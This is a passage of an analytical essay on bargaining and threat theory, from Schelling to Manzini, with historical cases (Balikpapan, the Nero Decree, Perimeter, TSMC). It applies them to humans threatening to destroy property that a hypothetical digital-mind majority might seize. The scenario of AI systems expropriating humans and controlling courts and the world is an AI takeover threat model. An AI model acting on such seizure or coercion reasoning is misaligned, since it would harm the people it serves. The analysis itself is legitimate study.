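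Under Nash's rule, the two sides settle where their fears of ruin are equal. An owner with square-root utility keeps a third of the property instead of half if the majority is indifferent to risk and the explosives are perfect. Foncel and Treich explain this disadvantage by treating the bargaining as a series of gambles. At every step, a bargainer who holds out for slightly more risks everything gained so far, so a more fearful bargainer stops sooner.

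Human owners would probably have the greater fear of ruin, since a steel mill might be an owner's entire livelihood but a negligible share of a digital majority's wealth. However, Foncel and Treich note that in conflicts where both sides divide their resources between arms and production, the more fearful side spends more on arms and, if the prize depends equally on what each side has left, is more likely to win. For owners, that might mean better explosives, but it wouldn't improve their bargaining position if they were known to be desperate for a deal.

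### Property that owners cannot destroy

Kurz and Aumann assume that a minority can destroy everything it owns, which is more plausible for some kinds of wealth than for others. In *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?*, Osborne (1984) splits wealth into labour and land. People can withhold their labour by striking. Landowners can ruin this year's harvest, but a majority can still take the land and grow the next one.

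In Osborne's model, the compromise always puts a higher marginal tax on land than on labour, because landowners have little to threaten with. Economists have long recommended the same pattern on the different grounds that taxing land does not reduce its supply. If a group needs just over half of the votes to expropriate the rest, the marginal tax rate on land in the model is 100%, so a person's wealth after tax doesn't depend on how much land they started with.

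The rates are lower if expropriation requires a larger majority. Let *a* be the share of votes that a group must exceed before it can take other people's property. For goods that owners can destroy, Osborne generalises Kurz and Aumann's result to a tax rate of

(1 − *a*)/(1 − *ga*)

Here *g* is one minus the degree of homogeneity of people's utility. If doubling everything a person consumes also doubles their utility, the degree is 1 and *g* is 0, which means the person is indifferent to risk. Square-root utility has degree ½, so *g* is ½. The formula assumes that everyone has the same Cobb–Douglas utility function, in which utility is a product of powers of the quantities consumed.

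With a simple majority, the rate is 50% if *g* is 0, 67% if *g* is ½ and 83% if *g* is 0.8. Osborne's rate for land approaches 2(1 − *a*) as *g* goes to 0, which is double the rate for destructible goods.

| Share of votes to exceed (*a*) | Destructible goods, *g* = 0 | Destructible goods, *g* = ½ | Land, *g* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3/4 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
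| 9/10 | 10% | 18% | 20% |

Supermajority rules help landowners because they create groups that can neither take property nor lose it. With a two-thirds threshold, any group with between one third and two thirds of the votes is in this position.

Extra political influence gives people only limited protection from tax. Osborne lets some people's votes count for more than others', and finds that those with more influence pay less tax at every level of wealth, but that their marginal rates stay the same. However, if influence grows faster than wealth, because richer people lobby more effectively, the tax system can become regressive, with the poor paying taxes to subsidise the rich.

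The presence of land also lowers the tax on labour. A bare majority that has seized all the land has more land per person than society as a whole, so each additional worker is worth more to it. Osborne's formula gives a tax of about 41% on labour if a simple majority can expropriate, utility depends equally on land and labour, and *g* is close to 0.

Osborne was writing about human democracies, so applying the model to a digital majority is an inference. In an economy where digital minds do nearly all the work, a human strike would destroy almost nothing. Digital minds would hold the kind of wealth taxed at the lower rate, while humans would hold land and raw materials, which are taxed at the higher rate. If the model carries over, humans could expect to keep very little of their land's value beyond an equal share of the common pool.

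Buildings and machines fall between Osborne's two categories, because their owner can wreck them but the seizer can still salvage the steel. Suppose a human's estate is worth 100, with 40 in land and ore and 60 in data centres. In the two-party calculation, the owner keeps nothing for the land and ore. For the data centres, the owner keeps 28.5 if the seizer expects wrecking to destroy 95% of their value, and about 14 if it expects wrecking to destroy 47.5%. That is between a seventh and just over a quarter of the estate, even before any counter-threat.

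The 100% rate also depends on the assumption that the majority can take whatever it likes. In his dissertation, Osborne considers a weaker majority that can only confiscate goods that people try to trade. A minority can then always consume what it owns instead of trading, and the compromise resembles an income tax on the gains from trade. Humans who could feed and house themselves from their own land would do better under this limit, but a seizer that wants the land itself has no obvious reason to accept it.

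### When both sides can destroy things

In Nash's rule, the two sides carry out their threats only if talks fail. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007) instead lets each side destroy things during the talks, as when a hostage-taker kills one hostage after a deadline passes and keeps negotiating over the rest.

Their two bargainers take turns. On each turn, a bargainer can rule out a small set of possible agreements and propose one of those that remain. If the other side refuses, it gets the next turn. Both slightly prefer to get any given outcome sooner.

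Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with a dispute between a firm and its union. The workers can stop maintaining the machines, which rules out the agreements best for management. Management can switch to a technology that needs a minimum number of working hours, which rules out the short working weeks best for the union. Each side can therefore damage the other's prospects without damaging its own.

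The possible agreements fill an area on a graph with one side's benefit on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Each side wants to cut away the corner of this area that the other likes best. If both can cut equally fast, they would end up at the point on the outer edge where a straight line from the origin divides the area in half. Both can work this out in advance, so they agree on that point immediately and destroy nothing.

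If one side can destroy more per turn than the other, the line divides the area in proportion to their destructive power. When two risk-neutral parties divide a sum of money, the area is a triangle, and each side's share of the money equals its share of the total destructive power. An owner facing an equally destructive seizer keeps half. If the seizer is 9 times as destructive, the owner keeps 10%, and if it is 99 times as destructive, the owner keeps 1%.

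These numbers are unfavorable to an owner with inferior technology, and the owner's real position may be worse. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that both sides can aim their destruction, which they contrast with Kurz and Aumann's model, where people can destroy only their own property. An owner who blows up a steel mill rules out both the agreements that favored the owner and those that favored the seizer. The seizer can aim much better, for example by cutting off the electricity to the owner's house while leaving the mill untouched.

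The peaceful ending also depends on each side knowing what the other can destroy. Dasgupta and Maskin expect that bargainers who are unsure of this would usually destroy something before settling. They suggest that strikes are partly a way of finding out how much damage the other side can do. A human owner may have good reason to hide explosives, since a seizer that finds them can disable them. But hiding them better makes it more likely that the seizer will underestimate them and that the owner will have to blow something up to be believed.

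### A minority that can never join the majority

In Kurz and Aumann's model, a majority can form among any set of people. The person who owned 6 in the three-person example did well partly because either of the other two might have wanted them as an ally. Humans facing a united digital majority could not expect any of its members to ally with them.

A paper by Aumann, Kurz and Neyman models a society of citizens, who can vote, and noncitizens, who can't. Everyone starts with one unit of a good, and noncitizens can destroy theirs. When utility is linear, citizens end up with three times as much as noncitizens. If the two groups are equally large, each citizen gets 1.5 units and each noncitizen gets 0.5. Everyone would have kept 1 unit if all could vote, so noncitizens lose half their wealth by being excluded.

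The noncitizens still keep half of what they own but lose their share of the tax revenue, which goes entirely to the voters. For the human who owned 1,001 units among 1,000 digital minds, that share was only 0.5 units, so exclusion would make little difference to someone with that much property they can destroy. It would make a big difference to humans who own little and to those who own only land. The latter would get nothing instead of the average share they would have received under equal division.

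Supermajority rules also fail to protect a minority that is always excluded from the winning coalition. A 90% threshold protects a minority that can sometimes find enough allies to block a vote. Digital minds that outnumber humans a thousand to one have 99.9% of the votes, so if they always vote together, the human owner of a data centre can again expect to keep at most half of their wealth.

Rich owners might hope to buy votes instead. Aumann and colleagues show that this can work very well for public goods, which everyone can use once they exist. In their example, there are equal numbers of television fans and book lovers, but only the television fans can vote. The book lovers need to pay only slightly more than half of the voters to support libraries, and the voters compete for the money until the price of a vote is close to zero. A television fan loses almost nothing by selling a vote,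 because each vote has so little effect on the programmes.

When the vote is about taking people's property, the price of a vote stays high because a voter who ends up on the losing side can lose their own wealth and gets no part of anyone else's. And if the digital majority votes as one, the humans can't lower the price by making sellers compete.

It also would not help humans much if the majority ruled by force instead of by voting. Osborne finds in his dissertation that other distributions of power, such as one in which a group's power is proportional to its size, lead to the same wealth tax as majority rule.

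A more serious problem is that all these models assume agreements hold. An owner who pays half of their wealth this year may face the same demand next year, and after five rounds would have only 3% left. The majority might promise to ask only once, but it would have trouble making that promise credible, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. An owner who expects further demands gains less by paying the first, and so has less reason not to destroy everything immediately. This makes the threat more believable but a peaceful settlement harder to reach.

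Historical evidence can't easily show which threats belong in the models. Osborne points out that economists can usually learn what people are able to do by watching what they do, but a successful threat is not carried out. Strikes and other breakdowns in bargaining offer some clues about what workers can threaten. Human owners have not yet bargained with a digital majority, so the value of *x* it would assign to a threat is a guess.

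## Whether the owner would carry the threat out

In the formula for expected destruction, *q* is the chance that an owner with working explosives sets them off. The worked examples use 80% or 100% for *q*, which may be too high. By the time the owner has to decide, the seizer already has the steel mill, and blowing it up won't get it back. The explosion may also destroy the owner's livelihood or provoke the seizer into doing something worse.

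### The last move

Game theorists analyse such a threat by starting from the last decision, a method called backward induction. Here, the seizer first decides whether to take the mill, and if it does, the owner then decides whether to blow it up.

The table uses the same numbers as before: the mill is worth 100, attacking costs the seizer 5, peace brings it 10, and the blast ruins 95% of the mill. The added assumption is that an owner who hands over the mill intact can keep a house worth 2 on the site.

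| Outcome | Seizer gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Seizer leaves the mill alone | 10 | 100 |
| Seizer attacks, owner hands over the mill | 95 | 2 |
| Seizer attacks, owner blows it up | 0 | 0 |

At the second step, the owner compares 2 with 0 and hands over the mill. The seizer can work this out in advance, so at the first step it compares 95 with 10 and attacks. Although the explosives are nearly perfect, *q* is zero, so expected destruction is zero. To deter this seizer, *x* has to reach 0.85, which requires a *q* of about 0.9. The seizer must therefore be almost sure that the owner will carry out the threat, even though doing so would leave the owner worse off.

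*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes threats of mutual harm, such as the owner's threat to destroy the property, from threats to fight back when attacked. Someone who threatens to fight back is usually just describing what they would want to do anyway. Someone who threatens mutual harm has no reason to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it, but does have a reason to commit to carrying it out, because they won't have to if the threat works.

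If the threat fails, the owner won't want to lose the house and the seizer won't want to lose the mill, so both will look for a reading of the threat under which nothing has to explode. They might say, for example, that the seizer has only "taken over the management". Schelling concludes that a threat should leave as little as possible to judgement, since any loophole the other side can see makes the threat less believable from the start.

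### Compensation and safe treatment

Real owners may want revenge. Suppose denying the mill to the seizer is worth 8 to the owner. The owner would then rather blow up the mill than keep the house, so the threat is credible and the seizer does better to stay away.

But the seizer can improve its offer. If it pays 10 for an undamaged mill, the owner accepts and the seizer nets 85. It could pay up to 85 and still do at least as well as by leaving the mill alone. An owner would refuse every such offer only if they would rather see the mill in ruins than receive 85% of its value. A milder grudge determines how much the owner is paid but doesn't prevent the seizure.

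The offer also has a credibility problem, because the seizer may have little reason to pay once the owner has removed the explosives. Schelling's remedy for this kind of distrust is to divide one large exchange into many small ones. The seizer could pay a little for each charge the owner removes, so that neither side ever risks more than one instalment. It would also help if former owners lived comfortably under the seizer, since the next owner would then have evidence that surrender is bearable.

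An owner who expects to die anyway gains nothing by surrendering and has nothing more to lose from punishment, so even a faint wish for revenge makes a threat to destroy property believable. Such threats are therefore most credible against a seizer that kills everyone it defeats and least credible against one known to be lenient.

A digital majority that wants working factories would then have a reason to make humans a credible promise of safety, which many owners would value more than the factories. The majority would lose that reason if it saw living humans as a danger in themselves, or if it could disable the explosives first. An owner who expects to die may still have something to lose, such as children who could survive.

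### Tying one's own hands

An owner who isn't vengeful can try to remove the option of backing down. Schelling states the paradox as "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A mill owner could sign a similar contract and forfeit a large sum if the mill ever passes to a seizer undamaged.

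Even in the housing market, Schelling points out, the seller can get around the contract by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Making bets with many people helps, since the seller then has to find and pay all of them. A mill owner facing a digital majority has a bigger problem, because the contract works only if a court will enforce it after the seizure and the owner still has something to forfeit. An owner who loses one plant to a government but keeps a fortune abroad meets both conditions, but neither holds if the seizer takes everything the owner has and also takes over the courts.

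The owner can also delegate the demolition, either by giving an agent instructions that nobody can change in time or by choosing an agent with different incentives. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. A demolition firm might blow up the mill for the same reason, if failing to do so would lose it customers. After a final seizure, however, the firm would have no customers to lose. Its employees would also have their own lives to protect, and the seizer could offer them money. The owner could look for fanatics instead, but they might use the explosives in peacetime.

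Owners could also stake their own reputation on carrying out the threat. A union that negotiates with many plants can hold out at one of them because giving in would weaken its position at the others. This works only if others would hear about a concession and there will be later negotiations with them. If a seizer takes everything in one week, the owner has no later negotiations in which a reputation for ruthlessness would help.

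Some commitments don't depend on any of these people or institutions. Schelling mentions a person who visibly carries explosives that will go off if anyone attacks, and who deters attackers better by having no control over the explosives. An automatic device on the mill would work on the same principle, though it would have its own difficulties.

### Destroying a little at a time

An owner's threat may also be more credible if it is divided into a series of small losses. Schelling observes that a government is unlikely to cut off all its aid to an ally over some misspent money, but it can cut a little for each misuse, and the first few cuts make the later ones credible.

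Manzini, in *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, works out when such a series is credible. A union and a firm bargain over the firm's profits, which are worth 1. The union proposes a split. If the firm refuses, the union can destroy part of the profits, and then the firm makes a counter-offer. If the union refuses that, it proposes again. Both are impatient, so a payment in the next round is worth only *δ* times the same payment now, where the discount factor *δ* is less than 1.

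Manzini first considers strategies that depend only on how much is left, and finds two equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by departing. In one, the union never destroys anything and gets 1/(1 + *δ*), the result Ariel Rubinstein had found in 1982 for bargaining without destruction. In the other, the union destroys something every time the firm refuses its offer. Let *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the amounts it plans to destroy. Its share is then

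[1 + *δ*(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*δ*² + *c*<sub>3</sub>*δ*⁴ + …)] / (1 + *δ*)

The firm accepts the first offer in both cases, so nobody destroys anything.

The second equilibrium requires each act of destruction to be worth carrying out when the time comes. The condition is

*c*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ *δ*(*c*<sub>*n*+1</sub> + *c*<sub>*n*+2</sub>*δ*² + *c*<sub>*n*+3</sub>*δ*⁴ + …)

The left side is what the union destroys now, and the right side is the discounted value of the destruction it can still threaten. If the union fails to act, the firm stops believing the later threats and play moves to the equilibrium without destruction. The union therefore destroys something now to keep its remaining threats credible, which is worth doing only if those threats are large enough.

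Suppose a share *α* of the profits survives each round of destruction. The union's share becomes

(1 − *αδ*)/(1 − *αδ*²)

If *α* and *δ* are both 0.9, this is 0.19/0.271, or about 70%. Without destruction the union would get 1/1.9, or about 53%.

If the firm unexpectedly refused, the union would carry out its threat because doing so would get it a better offer. If the union destroys 10% of the profits, 0.90 is left and the firm's next offer to it is 0.57. If the union holds back, all of the profits survive but the firm offers only 0.47. After the destruction, the firm would be left with 0.33 in the next round, which is worth 0.30 today, exactly what it gets by accepting the first offer.

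The union gets a larger share by threatening to destroy more per round, as long as the threat is credible. When *δ*, which measures patience, is 0.9, the union can credibly threaten to destroy up to about 42% of what remains each round, which would get it 90% of the profits. A threat to destroy more isn't credible, because the union would lose too much of what it hopes to share. If *δ* is below about 0.62, no plan to destroy a fixed proportion of what remains each round is credible. As *δ* approaches 1, the union's share approaches 100%, however little it destroys per round.

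This seems like good news for owners, but it depends on the property never running out. Suppose a mill has ten furnaces and the owner plans to destroy one per round. When only one is left, destroying it would leave nothing to bargain over, so the owner would spare it. The seizer knows this, so destroying the ninth furnace cannot make it fear for the tenth, and the owner has no reason to destroy the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier furnace, so the seizer has no reason to believe the threat at all. Manzini shows that this happens with any plan that would use up the property in a finite number of steps or stop after a fixed number. Destroying 10% of the remainder each round avoids the problem in theory, because something always remains, but seems hard to do with ten furnaces.

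The equilibrium without destruction exists even where the threat is credible. An owner who expects 70% may meet a seizer that expects the owner to settle for 53%. If strategies can also depend on what each side did earlier, the owner can end up with any share between 53% and 70%, and agreement may be long delayed.

A more basic objection is that the firm in this model can only accept, refuse or make a counter-offer, whereas a superior seizer may be able to take the profits by force. If it can seize the mill after one round of damage, it gets the surviving 90, less the 5 it spends on the attack, so it has no reason to accept 30. Destroying the property piecemeal warns such a seizer and gives it time to attack. The approach suits things that nobody can take by force, such as a worker's effort, which is Manzini's own example.

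### A seizer that refuses to yield

The seizer can bind itself too. Schelling describes police officers who carry numbered tickets that they can't erase. Once an officer has written down the licence number, threats from the driver are useless, so the officer does this before speaking to the driver. A digital majority could start a seizure that none of its members can call off, or refuse to receive messages from owners. If the owner has also made an irreversible commitment, the mill explodes and both sides lose, so each has an incentive to commit first and to make sure the other knows.

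A seizer that faces many owners can also protect a reputation for attacking despite threats. Suppose the first of 1,000 owners has wired a mill with explosives and is certain to detonate them if attacked. Attacking gets the seizer 0 and leaving the mill alone gets it 10, so it should yield if only this mill matters. But if attacking persuades just one other owner not to install explosives, the seizer can take that owner's mill for a net 95 instead of leaving it alone for 10, and this gain of 85 outweighs the 10 it gave up on the first mill.

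This argument faces a well-known difficulty, the chain-store paradox, which the German economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local trader decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain shares. Everyone can foresee that, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. This backward induction implies that the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would still fight in the early towns if he were running the chain.

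David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that if traders think there is a small chance that the chain prefers price wars, a chain that doesn't prefer them still has a reason to fight early on. Sharing the market even once would reveal its real preference.

Their model applies to the mills only if owners who don't resist do better than owners who resist and fail. Say an owner gets 20 for surrendering quietly, 100 if a threat works, and −60 if the seizer attacks anyway and punishes the owner. Compared with surrendering, a threat then gains 80 if it works and loses 80 if it fails. If 1,000 owners face the seizer one at a time, and each thinks there is a 1% chance that the seizer prefers to attack whatever it would lose, the first 994 surrender quietly and only the last six might make a threat.

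A seizer's reputation for never yielding discourages owners from installing explosives only if the seizer also offers decent terms to those who submit or threatens to punish those who destroy their property. Otherwise, an owner about to be seized loses everything either way and may as well install the explosives, whatever the seizer did to the previous owner.

The same kind of doubt can help an owner who has many mills. If the seizer takes them one at a time and thinks the owner might be a fanatic, even an ordinary owner has reason to destroy the first few. The seizer can avoid this by taking all the mills at once.

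The seizer gains as little from carrying out a counter-threat as the owner does from blowing up the mill. But the seizer will probably deal with other owners later, while the owner won't face other seizers, so the seizer has more reason to follow through. However, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humans couldn't tell which AI designs to trust, human owners would have trouble verifying a digital majority's commitments to punish them or to leave them in peace.

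### Balikpapan, 1942

Japan made such a counter-threat against the Dutch at Balikpapan, an oil port on Borneo in the Netherlands East Indies. According to the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator, the oil works there produced 1.2 million tons of petrol, lubricants, fuel oil and paraffin a year and employed about 7,000 local workers.

Japanese leaders had long expected the Dutch to burn the oil. IMTFE's *Conventional War Crimes (Atrocities)*, a chapter of the Tokyo tribunal's judgment on Japan's wartime leaders, quotes what Foreign Minister Matsuoka told his German counterpart on 29 March 1941. Matsuoka said he would leave the Indies alone if he could, because an attack might set the oil fields on fire and it would take one or two years to get them working again. So the prospect of destruction had some influence in Tokyo. But that summer the United States, Britain and the Dutch cut off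 Japan's oil, which sharply reduced what Japan gained by leaving the Indies in peace (*B* in the model).

On 20 January 1942, with a Japanese invasion force on its way, two captured Dutch officers brought the commander at Balikpapan an ultimatum. He was to surrender the town intact, or the Japanese would kill all the Europeans. The commander replied that he had to carry out the demolition instructions the Dutch authorities had given him. His men blew up or burned the wells, refinery and port, and Japanese troops landed on the night of 23 January. On 24 February they drove between 80 and 100 people into the sea and shot them, after mutilating some with swords. A Dutch sailor who escaped testified that the Japanese did this because they had not received the refinery intact (Gisborne Herald, *Japanese Massacre*, 1946).

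The counter-threat failed partly because it came too late. Dutch teams had started the demolition on 18 January, two days before the ultimatum arrived. The commander's reply also fits Schelling's account of an agent whose instructions come from someone out of reach. The people who had set the policy were not in Balikpapan, and many of the engineers who carried it out left for Java by air. The dead included priests and hospital patients who had no say in the decision.

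Unlike an owner facing a final seizure, the Dutch also had a military reason to destroy the oil. They were still at war, had allies, and expected the oil to fuel Japanese ships and aircraft. Destroying it was useful even after they had lost the town, so they didn't need a reputation or a binding contract to go through with it. Humans who had permanently lost everything to a digital majority would have no war effort left to protect. Balikpapan is good evidence that a threat of massacre doesn't always stop a demolition, but weaker evidence that defeated owners would act out of spite.

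Japan's willingness to carry out its own threat is easier to explain, since it still had other oil fields to capture. The IMTFE cites a draft Foreign Ministry policy of October 1940 that called for severe punishment of those responsible for destroying important resources, and infers that the government adopted it. If Japan aimed to deter other demolitions, it didn't succeed everywhere. The tribunal records another massacre of male personnel at Blora on Java, apparently connected with the demolition of the nearby Tjepu oil fields. It is unclear whether the Dutch on Java had heard about Balikpapan by then. The Japanese had the Balikpapan oil installations running again by June 1942, much sooner than Matsuoka had feared.

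### Germany, March 1945

Three years later, Adolf Hitler ordered a far larger demolition, and many of those supposed to carry it out refused. In March 1945 his armaments minister, Albert Speer, reported that the German economy could last only four to eight more weeks and urged him to help the population survive. According to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*, Hitler answered that there was no need to worry about what Germans would require for basic survival.

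On 19 March Hitler issued the order now known as the Nero Decree. The text, in *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, makes the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, responsible for destroying industrial and supply installations and requires the army to help them. It also declares any orders to the contrary void, in a clear attempt to leave subordinates no discretion.

Most of German industry still escaped the decree, though retreating troops blew up many bridges. Speer protested in writing on 29 March, and the next day he persuaded Hitler to sign an amendment that put Speer's ministry in charge of carrying out the decree. He used that authority to have plants temporarily disabled instead of destroyed. Army officers, local officials and factory managers also stalled. Speer had good reason to exaggerate his part when he was on trial at Nuremberg, and the resistance of so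 many other people suggests that the decree would have been hard to carry out even if he had not opposed it.

Hitler resembled the owner who expects to die anyway. He killed himself six weeks after signing the decree and had little to lose from the ruin of German industry. But the managers and workers expected to survive the war, and they would need the factories, power stations and waterworks afterwards. A seizer who estimated *q* from Hitler's state of mind would have greatly overestimated it.

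Destroying large industrial property usually takes many people, and each of them can hesitate, take a bribe or hope for decent treatment from the new owner. The Dutch teams at Balikpapan were small, most of their members did not expect to make a living from the refinery under Japanese rule, and their superiors had arranged to fly many of them out. An owner who relies on employees to blow up a steel mill would need to offer them a similar escape, which might be impossible if a digital majority controlled the whole world.

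## Dead-man switches and remote disabling

An owner who can't count on employees to blow up a steel mill can have a machine do it. A dead-man switch acts automatically when its holder stops preventing it or when a set event occurs. Some trains have one that applies the brakes if the driver collapses and releases a pedal.

In the earlier example, the owner handed over the mill to keep a house worth 2. If a switch blows up the mill as soon as soldiers enter, the owner's wish to keep the house no longer matters, and the seizer does better to stay away. The seizer also can't bargain for the mill after the attack, because it has already been destroyed.

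A dead-man switch makes the owner's resolve matter less only if the owner cannot turn it off. If an override code exists, the seizer can capture the owner and demand the code, and the owner's resolve matters as much as it would without the switch.

### The parts of a switch

A switch needs a rule that defines a seizure, a way of detecting one, and a means of destruction. For the switch to deter, the seizer also needs evidence that all three exist. With a switch, *q* in the formula for expected destruction measures how reliably it fires rather than how willing the owner is to fire it.

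A dead-man switch can detect a seizure through a sensor or through the loss of a regular signal. A seizer can defeat a sensor, such as a pressure plate at the factory gate, by cutting the wire to the charges. With a missed-signal switch, the owner sends a code every hour and the charges go off if the code stops arriving, so cutting the line that carries it causes the explosion. A storm that brings down the line also sets off the charges, and a seizer that learns to forge the code can prevent the explosion indefinitely.

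Combining sensors can reduce false alarms, but requiring them all to agree can weaken the threat. Suppose each sensor detects 95% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any year, and the blast ruins 95% of the mill. With one sensor, expected destruction is 0.90, which is enough to deter a seizer whose threshold is 0.85. A cautious owner might install three sensors and fire the charges only if all three agree. False alarms almost disappear, but the switch now detects only 86% of attacks, so expected destruction drops to 0.81, which is too low to deter the seizer.

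A switch that fires when any two of its three sensors agree works better than either design. It detects 99% of attacks, and two sensors give false alarms in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. But these figures assume the sensors fail independently. An earthquake could set off all three, and a technologically superior seizer would try to jam them all.

The hardest part may be proving that the switch works as claimed. An owner can demonstrate the charges by blowing up an old furnace, but can't easily show that no override exists. Letting the seizer inspect the whole design would prove this, but it would also show the seizer how to disable the switch by surprise.

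### Kahn's doomsday machine and Perimeter

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic deterrence, a "doomsday machine" able to destroy all human life and connected to a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine met most of these criteria, but he rejected it because nobody could control it, and it would kill everyone if deterrence failed for any reason.

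Destroying a steel mill would be a much smaller disaster than setting off Kahn's doomsday machine, so the mill's owner can more reasonably give up control to an automatic switch. The threat is also weaker, because the attacker would lose only the mill it came to seize rather than everything it has.

The Soviet Union built a system along these lines, called Perimeter, and put it on duty in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked, drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had helped develop it. Leaders had to activate it in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and tested whether its links to the military command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could send up command rockets to broadcast launch orders to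 the surviving missiles.

In this account, people still made the final decision. The Soviets had considered a fully automatic version but decided against it. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia hasn't published how it works now, so the claim that people still make the final decision rests mainly on the accounts of former insiders.

The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, and the American public learned of it only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A switch can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. According to Yarynich, Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders. If they were sure that retaliation would follow even if they were killed, they had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. A mill owner might benefit in the same way, because an owner who trusts the switch to work after a surprise attack doesn't have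 to blow up the mill at the first rumour of one.

### Ink and phone locks

Automatic destruction is already common on a small scale. Many guards' cash boxes contain ink that stains the banknotes if someone forces the box open or carries it too far from where it should be. The guard has no decision to make, so threatening the guard achieves less. Thieves have responded by trying to wash the notes, feeding stained ones into machines, or striking before the cash goes into the box. The ink's effect on robbery is hard to isolate because security companies tend to introduce it alongside tracking and other protection.

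Phone locks allow a better comparison. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which prevents anyone from reactivating a wiped iPhone without the owner's password. A 2014 report by New York's attorney general found that robberies of Apple products in New York City fell by 19% from the first five months of 2013 to the same months of 2014, while all robberies fell by about 10%. In the six months after the lock's introduction, iPhone robberies fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London compared with the six months before. Crimes involving Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock yet, rose by more than 40% in New York.

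These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But we would expect this contrast between the brands if thieves were avoiding the locked phones. The rise in Samsung thefts also suggests that the lock shifted some thefts to other victims. Owners who install switches may likewise protect themselves by shifting seizures to owners who don't.

Thieves later adapted, and London police recorded more than 100,000 stolen phones in 2024. Thieves sold locked phones for parts, snatched phones while they were unlocked, and watched owners type their passcodes. Some sent victims threats or fake Apple messages to get them to release the lock. Because owners can release it with a password in case of a false alarm, thieves can also frighten them into releasing it after a real theft.

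### The plan to break the nest

Taiwan's chip plants are the most debated modern case. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, on an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, which would make the island "not just unattractive if ever seized by force, but positively costly to maintain".

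McKinney and Harris call this deterrence by punishment, because they use "denial" for stopping an invasion militarily. In Snyder's terms it is partly denial, because China would not get the plants, and partly punishment, because China would also lose chips that its industries already depended on. McKinney and Harris put the share of China's chips made at home in 2020 at only 6%. The loss of chips corresponds to *H*, the harm to factories that depend on a rigged power station.

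To make the threat believable, their plan called for Taiwan's leaders to announce in advance that they would never let the industry fall into an adversary's hands. The United States and its allies would promise refuge to the engineers and plan their evacuation, which would remove know-how that explosives can't destroy. It would also give the staff a future elsewhere, as the Dutch did for many of the engineers at Balikpapan. An automatic mechanism might also destroy the plants "once an invasion was confirmed".

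McKinney and Harris don't say who or what would do the confirming. If a Taiwanese official has to do it, the mechanism has the same weakness as any other threat, because the official may hesitate or surrender. They also want the United States to reassure China that it doesn't support Taiwanese independence. In the model, this raises *B*, what the seizer gains from leaving things as they are.

McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, credits Liu Cixin's science fiction novel *The Dark Forest* as one inspiration for the plan. In the novel, humans hold off technologically superior alien invaders by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to the rest of the universe, which would get both destroyed. In the sequel, the aliens attack within minutes of the switch passing to a gentler holder, who doesn't use it. Though fictional, this illustrates the weakness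 of a deterrent that leaves the last decision to a person.

### Does China want the plants?

International Business Times' *Taiwan Should Destroy Its Chip Industry To Deter Chinese Invasion* reported Beijing's response that reunification was not about the chipmaker TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* agrees that China would be just as determined if Taiwan were a poor farming society.

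Beijing's denial is weak evidence, since a government that did want the plants would have the same reason to play down the threat. Some influential people in China do want them. Taipei Times (2022) quoted Chen Wenling, an economist at a research group overseen by China's main planning agency, as saying "we must seize TSMC", though one economist's speech doesn't establish government policy. McKinney replies that critics confuse the reason for wanting Taiwan with the decision to invade, which also depends on costs and benefits that include the chip industry.

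He is right about the logic, but a threat of destruction works best against a seizer that mainly wants what the owner can destroy. Suppose, for illustration, that Taiwan is worth 100 to China and the chip plants account for 10 of that. Even a perfect switch would then destroy only a tenth of the prize. By the earlier formula, it would deter an invasion only if the costs of invading and the benefits of peace already came to at least 90.

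The harm to China's existing industry might fill the gap, but a war would cause much of that harm anyway. In *Broken Nest*, a US Army War College podcast about the article, Cliff (2022) notes that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy. A war would probably end that trade. Cliff therefore agrees with Eric Chan of the US Air Force that losing the chip plants would add relatively little to China's losses. He also thinks the value of formal unification is almost entirely symbolic, so outsiders can't calculate how much Beijing would accept losing to achieve it. He still considers the proposal worth taking seriously, since anything that adds to China's losses from an invasion helps somewhat.

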